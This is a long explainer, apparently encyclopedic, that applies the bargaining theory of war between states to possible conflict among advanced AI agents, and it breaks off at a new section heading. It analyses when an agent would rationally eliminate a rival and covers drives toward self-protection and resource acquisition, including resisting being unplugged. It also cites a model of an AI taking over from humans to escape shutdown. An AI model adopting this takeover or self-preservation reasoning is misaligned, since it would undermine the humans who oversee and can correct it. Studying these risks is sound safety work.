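# Why advanced AI agents might fight one another: resources, rivals and first strikes

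## The theory of war between states and the AI agents it is applied to

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. One topic in the field is conflict between AI agents in a possible future where several powerful systems pursue different goals. They might fight over energy, computers and raw materials, as states have fought over land. They might also fight when neither wants what the other has, because each expects the other to destroy it if it waits. Researchers studying such wars borrow from the study of war between states. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist Fearon (1995), set out a bargaining model that much of the later literature builds on.

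### Which agents the theory concerns

The agents considered here are autonomous systems that plan over months or years, choose their own means and have enough power to do one another serious harm. Their goals differ, though not necessarily because of an engineering fault. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents that faithfully serve different people or organisations can still come into conflict if the interests they serve diverge. They use "conflict" broadly, to mean any case where agents with different goals fail to cooperate. War is the violent form of such conflict, in which one agent uses force to seize, disable or destroy what another depends on.

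Most AI agents today fall well short of this description. People set their tasks, companies own the computers they run on, and their operators supervise them and can withdraw their access. Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare and often highly controlled, as in automated warehouses, although some already traded assets worth millions of dollars or recommended actions to commanders in battle. If two trading agents damage each other's business, their owners can go to court or switch them off. The theory of war begins to apply when no one has that kind of power over the agents. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, and it is normal among states.

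### Why most goals give a reason to seek resources and avoid being stopped

Whether such agents would have anything to fight about depends on what they want, though according to one well-known argument, their specific goals matter little. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) claimed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and acquiring resources. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

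Omohundro's standard illustration, in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, even though nobody gave it a wish to live. Extra computing power would improve its play and money would pay for chess tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both. Survival and wealth are instrumental goals here, which the robot wants only as means to winning. A robot built to prove theorems or make paperclips would have reasons to survive and acquire resources too. Bostrom (2012) named the general claim the instrumental convergence thesis: sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones.

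Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, put part of this into mathematics. In their model, the universe is divided into regions, and an agent's total score is the sum of the scores it gives to each region's final state. The agent can use resources from one region to act in another. Suppose it doesn't care about the state of some region, but has a plan there that would return at least as many resources as it uses, as solar panels can return the energy used to build them. Carrying out the plan cannot lower the agent's total score, and any surplus may help it raise its score elsewhere. An agent's indifference to a region therefore doesn't imply that it will leave the region alone.

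The philosopher Gallow questions this thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, using decision theory to work out what an agent would tend to choose if its desires were drawn at random. He found a bias towards preserving its own desires, as Bostrom had supposed, and another towards choices that leave less to chance. But he found no good grounds to expect that such an agent would more often than not promote its own survival or gather resources. A fair reply is that his models contain no actions much like gathering resources for later use, which is the case Omohundro had in mind. The dispute matters less for agents that people build and deploy, because a developer who wants long, difficult projects done will select for systems that keep running and secure what they need.

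Even if the thesis is right, it does not by itself show that AI agents would go to war. Omohundro lists trade, along with theft, domination and murder, among the ways to obtain what others hold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that rational agents will trade and cooperate as long as this brings them more than taking by force, so the choice depends on how much they would lose by using force. Their model cannot be used to estimate those losses in a war, because it contains only one decision-maker. The regions in the model respond to the agent's actions by fixed rules, and nobody in them defends, threatens or makes an offer.

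An agent that used force against a rival of similar strength could suffer great losses or even be destroyed, so the drive for self-protection that makes it wary of the rival should also make it wary of a war it might lose. An abstract from Omohundro's site, Self-Aware Systems (2009), proposes that competing entities would make themselves so complex that others must waste resources on sensing and modelling them. Because this would burden every side, all of them would have an incentive to coexist. Weaker entities might survive beside stronger ones, because posing hard problems appears to be easier than solving them. This last step assumes P ≠ NP, a widely believed but unproven conjecture in computer science. The idea is speculative, but it shows how the same drives could lead to peace.

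### Fearon's bargaining model

Fearon's model includes a second party that also makes choices, which the argument from drives lacks. Two sides, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as the whole output of a group of power stations. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p and B wins it with probability 1 − p. Whoever wins, fighting also causes losses of a for A and b for B, measured in the same units as the prize. On average, then, war is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B.

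Suppose instead that they divide the prize peacefully, with a share x for A and the rest for B. A does better than it would by fighting if x is greater than p − a. B does better if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − b, or equivalently if x is less than p + b. Any x between p − a and p + b is therefore better than war for both sides. This interval is called the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the combined cost of war to the two sides.

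With p = 0.6 and costs of 0.1 each, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B. The total is only 0.8 because the fighting destroys 0.2. The bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. If they settle at 0.6, A gets 0.6 and B gets 0.4, each 0.1 more than it would get from a war on average.

The range remains even when one side is much stronger. If A's chance of victory were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1. B would have to accept much less, but both would still gain by settling. The range shrinks when the prize becomes more valuable relative to the damage because, as Fearon stresses, a and b measure the costs of war relative to what each side could win. If A's chance of victory were 0.6 and the prize became ten times as valuable while the damage stayed the same, a and b would each fall to 0.01 and the range would narrow to between 0.59 and 0.61. AI agents may well compete for stakes far larger than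 a border province, which could leave them correspondingly little room for error in bargaining.

War wastes something that both sides could have shared, and both know this beforehand, so the model still has to explain why anyone fights. The usual answer, that the attacker expected to gain more than it lost, is incomplete because the attacker might have gained even more by bargaining. In the example, war is worth 0.5 to A, but A could have had 0.6 without fighting. Anarchy is also an incomplete explanation. The lack of a world government explains why nothing stops states from using force, but not why they would choose force over a less wasteful method. Arguments that AI agents will fight because they all want resources have the same gap, since Fearon's model already assumes that each side would like to have everything, and a peaceful bargain still exists.

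The result rests on three assumptions. The two sides must know that there is one true probability of victory, even if their estimates differ. The prize must be divisible. Neither side may prefer a chance of winning everything to a guaranteed share worth the same on average. Fearon thought this last assumption was safe for states because their leaders normally want to keep what they have, with Hitler as a possible exception.

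This assumption is less safe for AI agents, because an agent might have a goal for which half the prize is worth much less than half as much as the whole. Say that A values a share x at x². War is still worth 0.5 to A, but a peaceful share must now be at least about 0.71 to match that, since 0.71 squared is roughly 0.5. B, who values shares in proportion to their size, will not concede more than 0.7, so the bargaining range disappears. The two could still save the costs of fighting by drawing lots for the whole prize, with a 0.6 chance for A, but this works only if the loser then hands the prize over.

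*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2024), a survey of the formal literature, lists further simplifications, including that each side acts as a single unit and that war settles the dispute permanently. States fit the first assumption badly, because leaders who order a war often leave soldiers and citizens to bear the losses. An AI agent might fit it better. It could run as thousands of copies in many places, and if they all serve the same goal, it makes sense to count them as one party. Even so, Omohundro expected each copy to keep protecting itself, since it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

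### Three reasons why bargaining can fail

Fearon's solution to the puzzle is that private information, commitment problems or indivisible prizes could keep two rational sides from finding a division inside the range, or from sticking to it.

Private information is what one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. Before their war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked immediately. In the model, the bargaining range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + a + b. If costs are again 0.1 each, and A puts its chance at 0.6 while B puts its own at 0.7, A will insist on at least 0.5 of the prize and B on at least 0.6, which adds up to more than the whole prize.

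Each side gains by overstating its strength, so neither has much reason to believe what the other tells it. Proving its strength can also weaken a side. Japan, for example, could not have explained how it planned to win without reducing its chance of winning. Uncertainty about resolve can lead to war in the same way, even when both sides agree on p. A side that does not know how much its opponent would tolerate may rationally demand a little more and accept some risk of a fight.

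A commitment problem arises when a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one of them would later gain by breaking it. This can happen even when the two sides understand each other. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland to the Soviet Union, largely because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Fearon traces related problems to the advantage of striking first and to shifts in power over time, and both are highly relevant to AI agents.

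Rivals may fight over a prize that cannot be divided, because neither can offer the other a share. A quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon found indivisibility the least convincing of his three explanations, because rivals can usually pay compensation, bring other issues into the deal or take turns. Powell (2006) went further, arguing that indivisibility is actually a commitment problem, because a coin toss could allocate a throne if the loser could bind itself to respect the result. AI agents would probably want energy and computing time, which are very easy to divide. An agent that insisted on having no capable rival would be an exception, because that demand cannot be met in part.

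*Conflict*, a chapter of the textbook AI Safety Book, gives much the same reasons why AI agents might fight one another, or fight people, when a settlement would be less harmful: power shifts, information problems and indivisible issues. These reasons carry over quite naturally because Fearon's argument was about rational, unified parties, which real states only approximate. It is less clear how strongly each cause would operate, since AI agents may have ways to disclose their strength or bind themselves that governments lack.

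*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. Two states can remain at peace for decades while keeping secrets and being unable to commit themselves to agreements, and explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a coin landed heads. Fearon accepts that secrecy and anarchy are always present in international politics, and regards his mechanisms as groundwork for asking which circumstances make those conditions dangerous. Applied to AI agents, the theory can therefore identify situations in which war would be rational, but not how often wars would occur.

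### Limited and total war

The model also does not specify what happens to the loser. The winner takes the whole prize, but the loser may survive without it or cease to exist, and that difference is central to a question about wars of elimination. In a limited war, a party fights for a bounded aim, and both sides continue to exist afterward. In a total war, as the term is used here, a party fights to destroy or permanently disempower its opponent.

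Whether a war is total or limited depends on the aims of those fighting, not the amount of force they use. An AI agent that erases every copy of another is fighting a total war, even if this takes ten minutes and very little energy. Two agents that wreck each other's machines for years over the division of a power grid are fighting a limited war if each would stop once it had the share it wanted.

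Other uses of similar words can cause confusion. Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* appeared in 1832, used "absolute war" to mean war as a pure concept, in which each side answers the other's efforts with greater ones until both reach the extreme, unrestrained by politics or friction. He used it as a standard for understanding real wars, which fall short of it. Historians often call a war total when a society puts its whole economy and population into the effort. The First World War was total in that sense, yet Germany lost it and survived as a state. AI agents have no civilian population to conscript, so the historians' sense would be of little use for understanding them.

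A defeated AI agent can also have its goals rewritten, an outcome between survival and destruction that has no close parallel among states. Omohundro suggested that a defeated system would accept changes that preserved some of its original goals if the alternative was complete destruction. If the victor replaces all of the loser's goals, the loser is permanently disempowered, because nothing is left that acts for the old goals, even though the program may still be running. A war that leaves the loser with some of its goals and some means to pursue them counts as limited, though the terms are harsh.

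In the basic model, the prospect of total war makes peace easier to reach. In the earlier example, p = 0.6 and war costs each side 0.1, so the bargaining range runs from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose that the loser now also forfeits its existence, which it values at 0.5. A loses with probability 0.4, so its expected cost rises by 0.2 to 0.3. B loses with probability 0.6, so its expected cost rises by 0.3 to 0.4. The bargaining range now runs from 0.3 to 1. Fearon similarly argues that if states care most about survival, weapons that raise the risk of total defeat can make war less attractive to both sides. The calculation assumes, however, that neither side gains anything from the other's disappearance itself.

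## Taking a rival's resources and removing the rival

If the winner of a war gains from its rival's disappearance as well as from taking its resources, there may be no peaceful division that both sides prefer to fighting. Whether this would apply to AI agents depends on what the winner gains and whether it could have gained the same thing without a war.

### Two motives for fighting

An agent has a resource motive if it fights to take and use what its rival holds. It has an elimination motive if it fights so that the rival will no longer exist or be able to act, whether or not it captures anything. One way to tell the motives apart is to ask what the agent would accept instead of victory. An agent with only a resource motive would be content if the rival handed over the disputed property and carried on elsewhere, while one with only an elimination motive would be content if the rival and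 all its property were destroyed.

An AI agent has a resource motive if, for example, it wants a rival's data centre because it has run out of computing power. Renting the data centre would meet its need just as well, and if it did fight, it would try not to damage the machines inside.

Suppose an agent is running a project that will take decades and worries that a rival will break into its systems. It wants to stop the rival from interfering, and destroying the rival's data centre would achieve that about as well as capturing it. This is an elimination motive, although the agent might not need to destroy the rival if it could make the rival permanently unable to attack.

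A harder case is an agent that objects to how a rival would use resources. An agent tasked with keeping a river free-flowing might oppose a rival that would dam the river for electricity. The agent has no use for the electricity and does not mind the rival existing, so a reliable promise to leave the river alone would end the dispute. But if the rival's only purpose is to build dams, any version of it that survived with a few machines would go back to the river, so the agent would have a motive to eliminate the rival.

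The motives often overlap, since taking a rival's computers also weakens the rival. But seeking power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives the example of friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could change the toppings by suggesting it. Each has power over the order without taking it from the others. In other circumstances, such as when two AI agents each want sole control of one power grid, an agent that seeks power will to some extent also seek to disempower others.

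### The bargaining range when victory removes the rival

One extra number in the bargaining model can represent the elimination motive. This extension is an illustration, not a published result. Let s be the victor's gain from its rival being gone, in the same units as the prize. War is worth p(1 + s) − a to A and (1 − p)(1 + s) − b to B, for a total of 1 + s − a − b. A peaceful division has only 1 to share out, so it can satisfy both sides only if s is no larger than a + b, their combined losses from fighting.

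In the earlier example, A wins with probability 0.6 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. If s is 0.1, A needs at least 0.56 of the prize and B at least 0.34, so the bargaining range runs from 0.56 to 0.66 and is half as wide as before. If s is 0.3, A needs 0.68 and B needs 0.42, which add up to more than the whole prize, so no division can satisfy both.

The elimination motive may also be one-sided. If A would gain 0.3 from B's absence and B would gain nothing from A's, then A needs 0.68 of the prize and B will concede up to 0.7, so peace is just possible. But if A's chance of victory rises to 0.9, war is worth 1.07 to A. A would then prefer to fight even if B surrendered the entire prize, because A also wants B gone. If A wanted only the resources, it would settle for 0.8. An elimination motive is therefore most dangerous in an agent that is confident of winning.

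These figures omit the value the loser places on its own existence. If each side sets that value at 0.5, as in the earlier illustration of total war, the largest s compatible with peace rises from 0.2 to 0.7. With s at 0.3 on both sides and A's chance of winning returned to 0.6, the bargaining range runs from 0.48 to 0.88. The risk of being eliminated therefore counteracts the incentive to eliminate a rival. An agent might care little about losing if hidden copies would carry on its work, but then its rival could not count on gaining s by defeating it.

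### Relief from danger and the cost of staying armed

The most obvious source of s is safety. An agent that shares the world with a capable rival has to guard against attack for as long as the rival exists. In a speculative online essay, the pseudonymous A. Nobody calls war between AGIs inevitable and describes one AGI eliminating another before it can become a threat. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.)

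*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) isolates this kind of gain in a model of an AI agent confronting humans, who may shut it down at any step. If the agent takes over, it takes a one-time penalty and then collects its usual reward with no risk of shutdown. It captures nothing that raises this reward, so its only gain is the removal of that risk. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. An agent facing another AI of similar strength would have to consider that it might lose, and that the rival might offer terms.

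Whether such terms could replace a war is similar to a question the political scientist Coe (2012) asked about states in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*. States at peace may still pay for armies, suffer sanctions or hand over tribute, and the standard bargaining models leave out these losses. Coe calls a peace with such losses "costly peace". If the losses are larger than those of a war, no division of what remains can satisfy both sides, even if neither has private information and the balance of power is stable.

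Coe uses this idea to explain three conflicts. He attributes the 2003 Iraq War to the expense of maintaining the balance of power between the United States and Iraq, and the civil conflicts in Iraq after the 1990–91 Gulf War to international sanctions. He attributes the American War of Independence to Britain's extraction of wealth from the colonies, which discouraged the colonists from producing it. Because he looked for cases that existing theories explained badly, these three can show that costly peace is a plausible cause of war but not that it is a common one.

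Arms spending has the same effect in the model as a gain from the rival's absence. Suppose A and B must each spend 0.15 on defence for as long as both exist. Peace then leaves 0.7 to divide, while war leaves 0.8 if the victor can disarm afterwards. Peace falls short by 0.1, as it did when s was 0.3.

A war's losses occur once, while defence uses resources every year, so which uses up more depends on how far ahead an agent plans. Suppose a war would destroy five years' worth of the two sides' output, while mutual defence takes 6 per cent of output each year. Over 20 years, the war would destroy 25 per cent of total output, far more than defence would take. Over 100 years, it would destroy 5 per cent, which is less than defence would take. Human leaders rarely plan a century ahead, but an AI agent that expects to last indefinitely, and cares about distant years as much as near ones, might do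 so.

But Coe also asks why two rational sides would accept a costly peace. If both could disarm, they would have more to divide than after a war or during an armed peace. In the example, inspections that used up 0.05 in total would leave 0.95. Coe argues that commitment problems and private information cause costly peace, just as they cause war. Each side stays armed because it can't be sure the other would keep to an agreement. An AI agent that wants its rival gone for safety therefore has a reason to fight only if no sufficiently reliable agreement is available.

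Coe argues that when peace costs more than war, fighting can leave both sides better off on average than staying at peace. Outsiders who prevent a war by making it more expensive may therefore leave both sides worse off, unless they also make peace cheaper. Two AI agents that deterred each other with ever larger arsenals would be in this position, because they would avoid war but keep paying for the arsenals.

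### Dislike of the rival's goals

Promises of safety do not help if an agent dislikes its rival's goals. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton distinguishes wars that both sides would have liked to avoid from conflicts in which no available outcome is better for everyone than fighting. A purely spiteful agent, for instance, acts as if its only aim were to make another agent do as badly as possible. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept any settlement except the one it prefers.

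Clifton thinks these pure cases are quite unlikely and that milder versions matter mainly because they narrow the bargaining range. If A and B in the model each value a loss to the other half as much as an equal gain to themselves, and war costs are 0.1 each, the range narrows from 0.2 to about 0.07. It reaches zero only when each side values the other's losses as much as its own gains. Moderate spite on both sides would therefore not cause a war on its own, but it would leave much less room for misjudging an opponent.

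Training could produce such preferences by accident. If developers select the agents that do best relative to their opponents, an agent can succeed by giving up some of its own performance when this harms its opponents more than itself. Clifton draws this possibility from evolutionary theories of spite. It is a reason for concern about training methods, not a finding about existing AI systems.

The agent that guards the river is not spiteful, because it objects only to what its rival does. The effect on bargaining depends largely on whether the harm grows with the rival's resources. Suppose each unit B holds harms A as much as a unit of A's own would benefit A. In the standard example, A's minimum share rises from 0.5 to 0.55, while B will still concede up to 0.7. The range of deals both would accept is narrower but still exists, because a larger share for A also reduces the harm. If B would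 do the same damage however little it kept, giving A a larger share would not reduce the harm. A harm of 0.3 would then have the same effect as a gain of 0.3 from B's absence.

The two could also bargain over conduct, with B leaving the river alone in return for a power station elsewhere. This works if B wants electricity and doesn't mind where it comes from. If B's final goal is the activity that A cannot tolerate, B has nothing to gain by giving it up. Baliga and Sjöström set aside comparable human disputes over sacred places, pride or ideology, where there may be no compromise that either side would accept. War is then Pareto optimal, meaning that no other outcome would be better for one side without being worse for the other. Better inspections or more binding treaties would not prevent such a war, because the two sides' preferences are incompatible.

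### Whether conquest has paid states

The motive to seize a rival's resources is only as strong as the value the victor can get from them. Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that ruthless invaders could repress opposition in industrial societies and force the population to collaborate, so that conquest brought in more than the occupation cost. Its cases included Germany's occupations in both world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. The finding challenged a view held by many scholars by the 1990s, that a modern economy was no longer worth conquering because a hostile population would strike, sabotage the factories and tie down the occupiers.

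This finding is narrower than the book's title suggests. The political scientist Brooks (1999) points out in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest* that Liberman's accounts leave out the cost of the fighting and of sanctions by other states, as well as the benefit of neutralising hostile neighbours. In effect, Liberman measured the return from a conquered territory's resources after the war was won, and deliberately excluded the benefit of eliminating a rival. He accepted that conquest is usually unprofitable once the cost of seizing the territory and the reactions of rival states are counted.

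Brooks also doubts that the cases are representative. Invaders tend to avoid countries that would be hard to subdue, and a population that gives in quickly during an invasion is likely to be easier to exploit afterwards. Germany extracted a great deal from France, but it might have done much worse in Britain, which it failed to conquer. The only case after 1945, the Soviet empire in Eastern Europe, also fits Liberman's argument badly. Brooks cites a RAND study that put the cost of the Soviet empire at up to 3 per cent of Soviet national product in 1980, with nearly two-thirds of it going to Eastern Europe. A 1988 report estimated Soviet subsidies to its allies there at $17 billion a year.

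Brooks argues that advanced economies have become less rewarding to conquer, even when nobody resists. Much of their wealth depends on what people know, and the most skilled people are often the best able to leave. Captured machines may be of little use without the workers trained to run them. A supervisor can easily see whether a labourer is digging, but can't easily tell whether an engineer is shirking or thinking about a hard problem. Investors are also unlikely to put money where the new ruler could seize it.

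Modern production is also spread across many countries. An invader that captures a car transmission factory still has to find engines and bodies elsewhere, and the factory's former customers will look for a safer supplier. Financial wealth moves even faster. When Iraqi forces searched the banks' computers in Kuwait City in August 1990, they found that the deposits had already gone abroad by electronic transfer.

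These arguments are mostly deductive, and Brooks says that none is decisive by itself. They also concern only the most advanced economies. In his later book *Producing Security*, Brooks concluded that the dispersal of production by multinational companies is a significant force for peace among the great powers, but he was less hopeful about other countries. For states, the evidence suggests that conquest can bring in a surplus under harsh rule but seldom covers the cost of the war.

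### What automation would change

Automation could weaken several of Brooks's reasons. In an advanced economy today, most income goes to people for their work, and workers are difficult to seize. A powerful state usually gains more by trading with its neighbours than by occupying them. If machines did almost all the work, most of the value would lie in property such as mines, power stations and computers. An AI agent that captured such property could run it with copies of itself. It would also lose less by destroying a trading partner, because it could do the partner's work itself.

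This argument is strong as far as labour is concerned, because a conqueror that brings its own workforce doesn't have to worry about engineers who flee or machines that only the old staff can operate. Dispersed supply chains would remain a problem, though, since a conqueror that restaffs a transmission factory still has to get engines from somewhere else. The argument also doesn't show that war would be better than a bargain. A more valuable prize narrows the range of deals that both sides would prefer to war, but doesn't eliminate it.

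How much an AI agent would gain by conquering a rival depends on which of the rival's assets survive the fighting and still work for a new owner. No AI agents have yet fought a war over property, so any estimate has to come from reasoning about the assets.

Computer chips are useful to almost anyone, because the same chip can run many different programs. But they are fragile, and need electricity, cooling and a steady supply of replacements. A losing agent could also destroy its chips or lock them with a secret key before the victor arrived. The main exception is a software attack, in which an agent breaks into the systems controlling a data centre and might take over thousands of working chips undamaged. Even then, it would capture only existing chips, since making new ones requires specialised factories and equipment in several countries.

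Energy supplies vary more in how well they survive a war. Coal in the ground and sunlight would outlast almost any war, but power stations and grids are easy to damage and slow to rebuild. Electricity is as useful to the victor as to the loser, but a captured power station is of little use if the lines to the victor's machines are down.

Land is the most durable of these assets. The loser of a war can't hide or delete it, and contamination that kept people out might not stop machines from mining ore or collecting sunlight. But land and the minerals and sunlight that come with it are also easy to divide before a war. The assets most certain to survive fighting are therefore among those that two agents could most easily share without fighting.

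A thief can copy model weights, the numbers that store what an AI system has learned in training, and gain their value without removing the owner. The owner can also delete them in moments or send copies elsewhere, much as the banks moved their deposits out of Kuwait. A victor that did capture a rival's weights would have a skilled system that still had the rival's goals. It would have to retrain the system or watch it closely, which is a more severe version of Brooks's problem of supervising engineers. An agent that wanted to eliminate its rival would care much more about the weights than one that wanted only its resources, because a single surviving copy could allow the rival to return.

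Automation therefore strengthens the resource motive mainly for land, energy and whatever computing power an agent can capture intact. An agent that wants these things has a reason to limit the damage, because it can't use a chip or power station it has destroyed, while an agent that only wants to remove its rival doesn't have that reason.

### How much an agent values a larger share

Two agents with the same chance of winning and the same losses from fighting can still differ in how willing they are to fight. The standard example assumes linear returns, meaning that twice the resources are worth twice as much. An agent that wants to make as many paperclips as possible might value resources this way. Only the losses from fighting deter such an agent, because it values a 60% chance of getting all the resources as much as a guaranteed 60% of them.

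Many goals have diminishing returns, so each additional unit of resources is worth less than the one before. Suppose A and B each value a share at its square root, and war still lowers the value each expects by 0.1. War is worth 0.5 to A, and so is a guaranteed share of 0.25, because the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. B would accept a share of 0.09. The bargaining range for A's share now runs from 0.25 to 0.91, more than three times its former width. Baliga and Sjöström build this kind of preference into their basic model, in which each side always prefers a share equal to its chance of winning to war.

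*Risk-Averse AIs* (Thornley and MacAskill, 2026) proposes that companies should train AI systems to have diminishing returns to resources. Such a system would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. It could have any final goal, including making paperclips, as long as it valued resources in this way. The proposal is meant to let people pay a badly aligned AI, one whose goals are not those its developers intended, to refrain from a risky rebellion against humans. The same preference would also make war between AI agents less attractive.

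Training an agent to have diminishing returns would also weaken it in negotiations. If only A has them, the range runs from 0.25 to 0.7, and a rival that knows this can push A towards the bottom of it. A developer that expects its agent to bargain with other companies' agents may therefore be reluctant to train it this way unless those companies do the same.

An agent with bounded utility reaches a point where more resources would add nothing. If A and B each need only 0.3 of the prize to do everything they want, both can be satisfied with 0.4 left over, and neither has a resource motive. Either might still want more than it needs as protection against the other, because extra resources can keep making an agent safer after it has no other use for them.

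An agent with bounded utility can still have a motive to eliminate a rival. Suppose an agent has everything it can use and values its situation at 1 and its destruction at 0, but believes there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival will eventually destroy it. Peace is worth 0.95. An attack with a 90 per cent chance of success is worth at most 0.9, so the agent stays at peace. If the chance of success were 99 per cent, attacking would be better unless the losses from the fighting exceeded 0.04. The agent would have little reason to attack an equal, but might attack a much weaker rival even if that rival had nothing it wanted.

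## Striking first and striking before a rival grows

An agent may be more likely to win a war if it attacks before its rival does, and its chance of winning may fall each year if the rival is growing faster. Either situation can make attacking rational for an agent that would otherwise have settled, even if it has no use for the rival's resources or objection to the rival's goals.

### Preemptive and preventive war

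In a preemptive war, one side attacks because it believes its rival is about to attack and striking first is an advantage. The usual example is Israel's attack on Egypt in June 1967. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and Israel's leaders concluded that war was coming. On the morning of 5 June, Israeli aircraft destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Historians disagree about whether Egypt meant to attack, but a war counts as preemptive if the attacker believed its rival was about to attack.

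In a preventive war, one side attacks because it expects its rival to be stronger later, even if the rival has no plans to attack soon. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) treats the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a preventive war that arose from uncertainty about whether Iraq had a hidden weapons programme. Saddam Hussein had no nuclear programme, but the Bush administration believed he did (*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, Political Violence at a Glance). Coe attributes the same war to the expense of containing Iraq. The two explanations are compatible, since a nuclear-armed Iraq would have been harder to contain.

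### Attacking out of fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the householder may expect the burglar to shoot, the burglar may guess that the householder expects this, and either may fire first to avoid being shot. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

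The security dilemma is a slower version of the problem, in which the steps one side takes to protect itself make its rival less safe. If A builds up its forces purely for defence, B cannot be sure of A's purpose and builds up its own, which seems to confirm A's fears. The political scientist Robert Jervis made the idea central to his field. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) summarises Jervis's main claim that states compete harder for security and war becomes more likely when technology, geography and politics make attacks easier and more effective. Jervis also thought the dilemma was milder when each side could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI agents might find it difficult to tell them apart, because skill at finding software flaws is equally useful for repairing one's own systems and breaking into a rival's.

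Fearon doubts that fear alone would lead two rational sides to war. If each would stay peaceful as long as the other did, and both know this, they should be able to solve the problem by talking. He also cites Powell's earlier argument that Schelling's spiral of fear can't arise between rational adversaries. Baliga and Sjöström get a different result by dropping the assumption that each side knows what kind of opponent it faces.

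In their model, two agents choose at the same moment whether to attack. Suppose they are competing for a prize worth 1, which they split equally if neither attacks. An agent that attacks a peaceful rival wins the prize with probability 0.8, and if both attack, each has an even chance. Each agent loses 0.2 in any war. Each also has a private penalty for attacking, such as a reluctance to break its word, which the other cannot observe. This penalty is equally likely to take any value between 0.09 and 0.295.

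Attacking a peaceful rival is worth 0.6 minus the private cost, so it beats peace only for agents with a private cost below 0.1, about one in twenty. The others prefer peace, but each has to allow for a one-in-twenty chance that its rival will attack, which makes attacking worthwhile for agents with private costs up to about 0.11. About one agent in ten will now attack, which raises the threshold again. With these numbers, the process continues until every agent attacks.

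Baliga and Sjöström call this the Hobbesian trap, because Thomas Hobbes thought most people would choose peace if they could be sure that others would too. Whether every agent ends up attacking depends on the most reluctant ones. If private costs ran from 0.09 to 0.5, about half of all agents would never attack, whatever they expected their rivals to do, and the process would stop with about one in twenty attacking. Training some AI agents to be strongly averse to attacking could therefore make the others less likely to attack too, provided they all knew how common the aversion was.

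Visible preparations can help too. In a version of the model where a side must mobilise before attacking, the agents most reluctant to attack may signal peaceful intent by not mobilising. This works only if agents that would attack a peaceful rival are rare enough, because those agents will exploit the gesture. Each side must also be able to see whether the other has mobilised. An army's preparations are hard to hide, but an AI agent might prepare an attack entirely inside its own computers.

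### When striking first leaves no stable division

If the advantage of striking first is large enough, war can be rational even when neither side has any doubts about the other. Let f be A's chance of winning if A strikes first, and g its chance if B strikes first. A can get f − a by attacking, where a is its cost of war, so it will keep to a peaceful division only if its share x is at least f − a. B wins with probability 1 − g if it strikes first, so it needs 1 − x to be at least 1 − g − b. This means that x can be no larger than g + b. A share that satisfies both sides exists only if

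f − g ≤ a + b.

A stable division therefore requires the first-strike advantage, f − g, to be no larger than the combined cost of war. With f = 0.7, g = 0.4 and costs of 0.1 each, A needs at least 0.6 of the prize and B at least 0.5, which add up to more than the whole prize. If war cost each side 0.2, A would need 0.5 and B 0.4, and any share for A between 0.5 and 0.6 would be stable.

Powell stresses that even in the first case there are deals both sides would prefer to war. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.55 if both attack at once. War is then worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B, so both would do better with an equal split, which gives each 0.5. But A could agree to the split and then attack first, which is worth 0.6 to A. Powell therefore treats a first-strike advantage as a kind of power shift, because a side that spends its turn bargaining gives its rival the chance to strike first.

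Fearon compares the two sides to gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. In many other situations, people keep agreements because anyone they cheat can retaliate later. A dead gunslinger can't retaliate, so expecting to deal with each other for many years does not help the two keep the peace. The same would be true of AI agents if one successful surprise attack could permanently disable the victim.

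This commitment problem arises only when striking first improves a side's odds of winning. Fearon finds that if attacking only means smaller losses than defending, the bargaining range narrows, but neither side gains by breaking a deal inside it. A higher risk of total defeat can also discourage war. A cyberweapon that either disables a rival completely or fails completely could therefore make a cautious agent less willing to fight, as long as striking first did not also improve its odds.

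A modest first-strike advantage and the elimination motive can together cause a war that neither would cause alone. Suppose f = 0.6, g = 0.5 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. A then needs 0.5 of the prize to accept peace and B needs 0.4, so peace is possible. If the victor also gains 0.1 from its rival's absence, A needs 0.56 and B needs 0.45. These add up to 1.01, more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. Without the first-strike advantage, the same gain would leave the total at 0.9.

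### When a rival is growing

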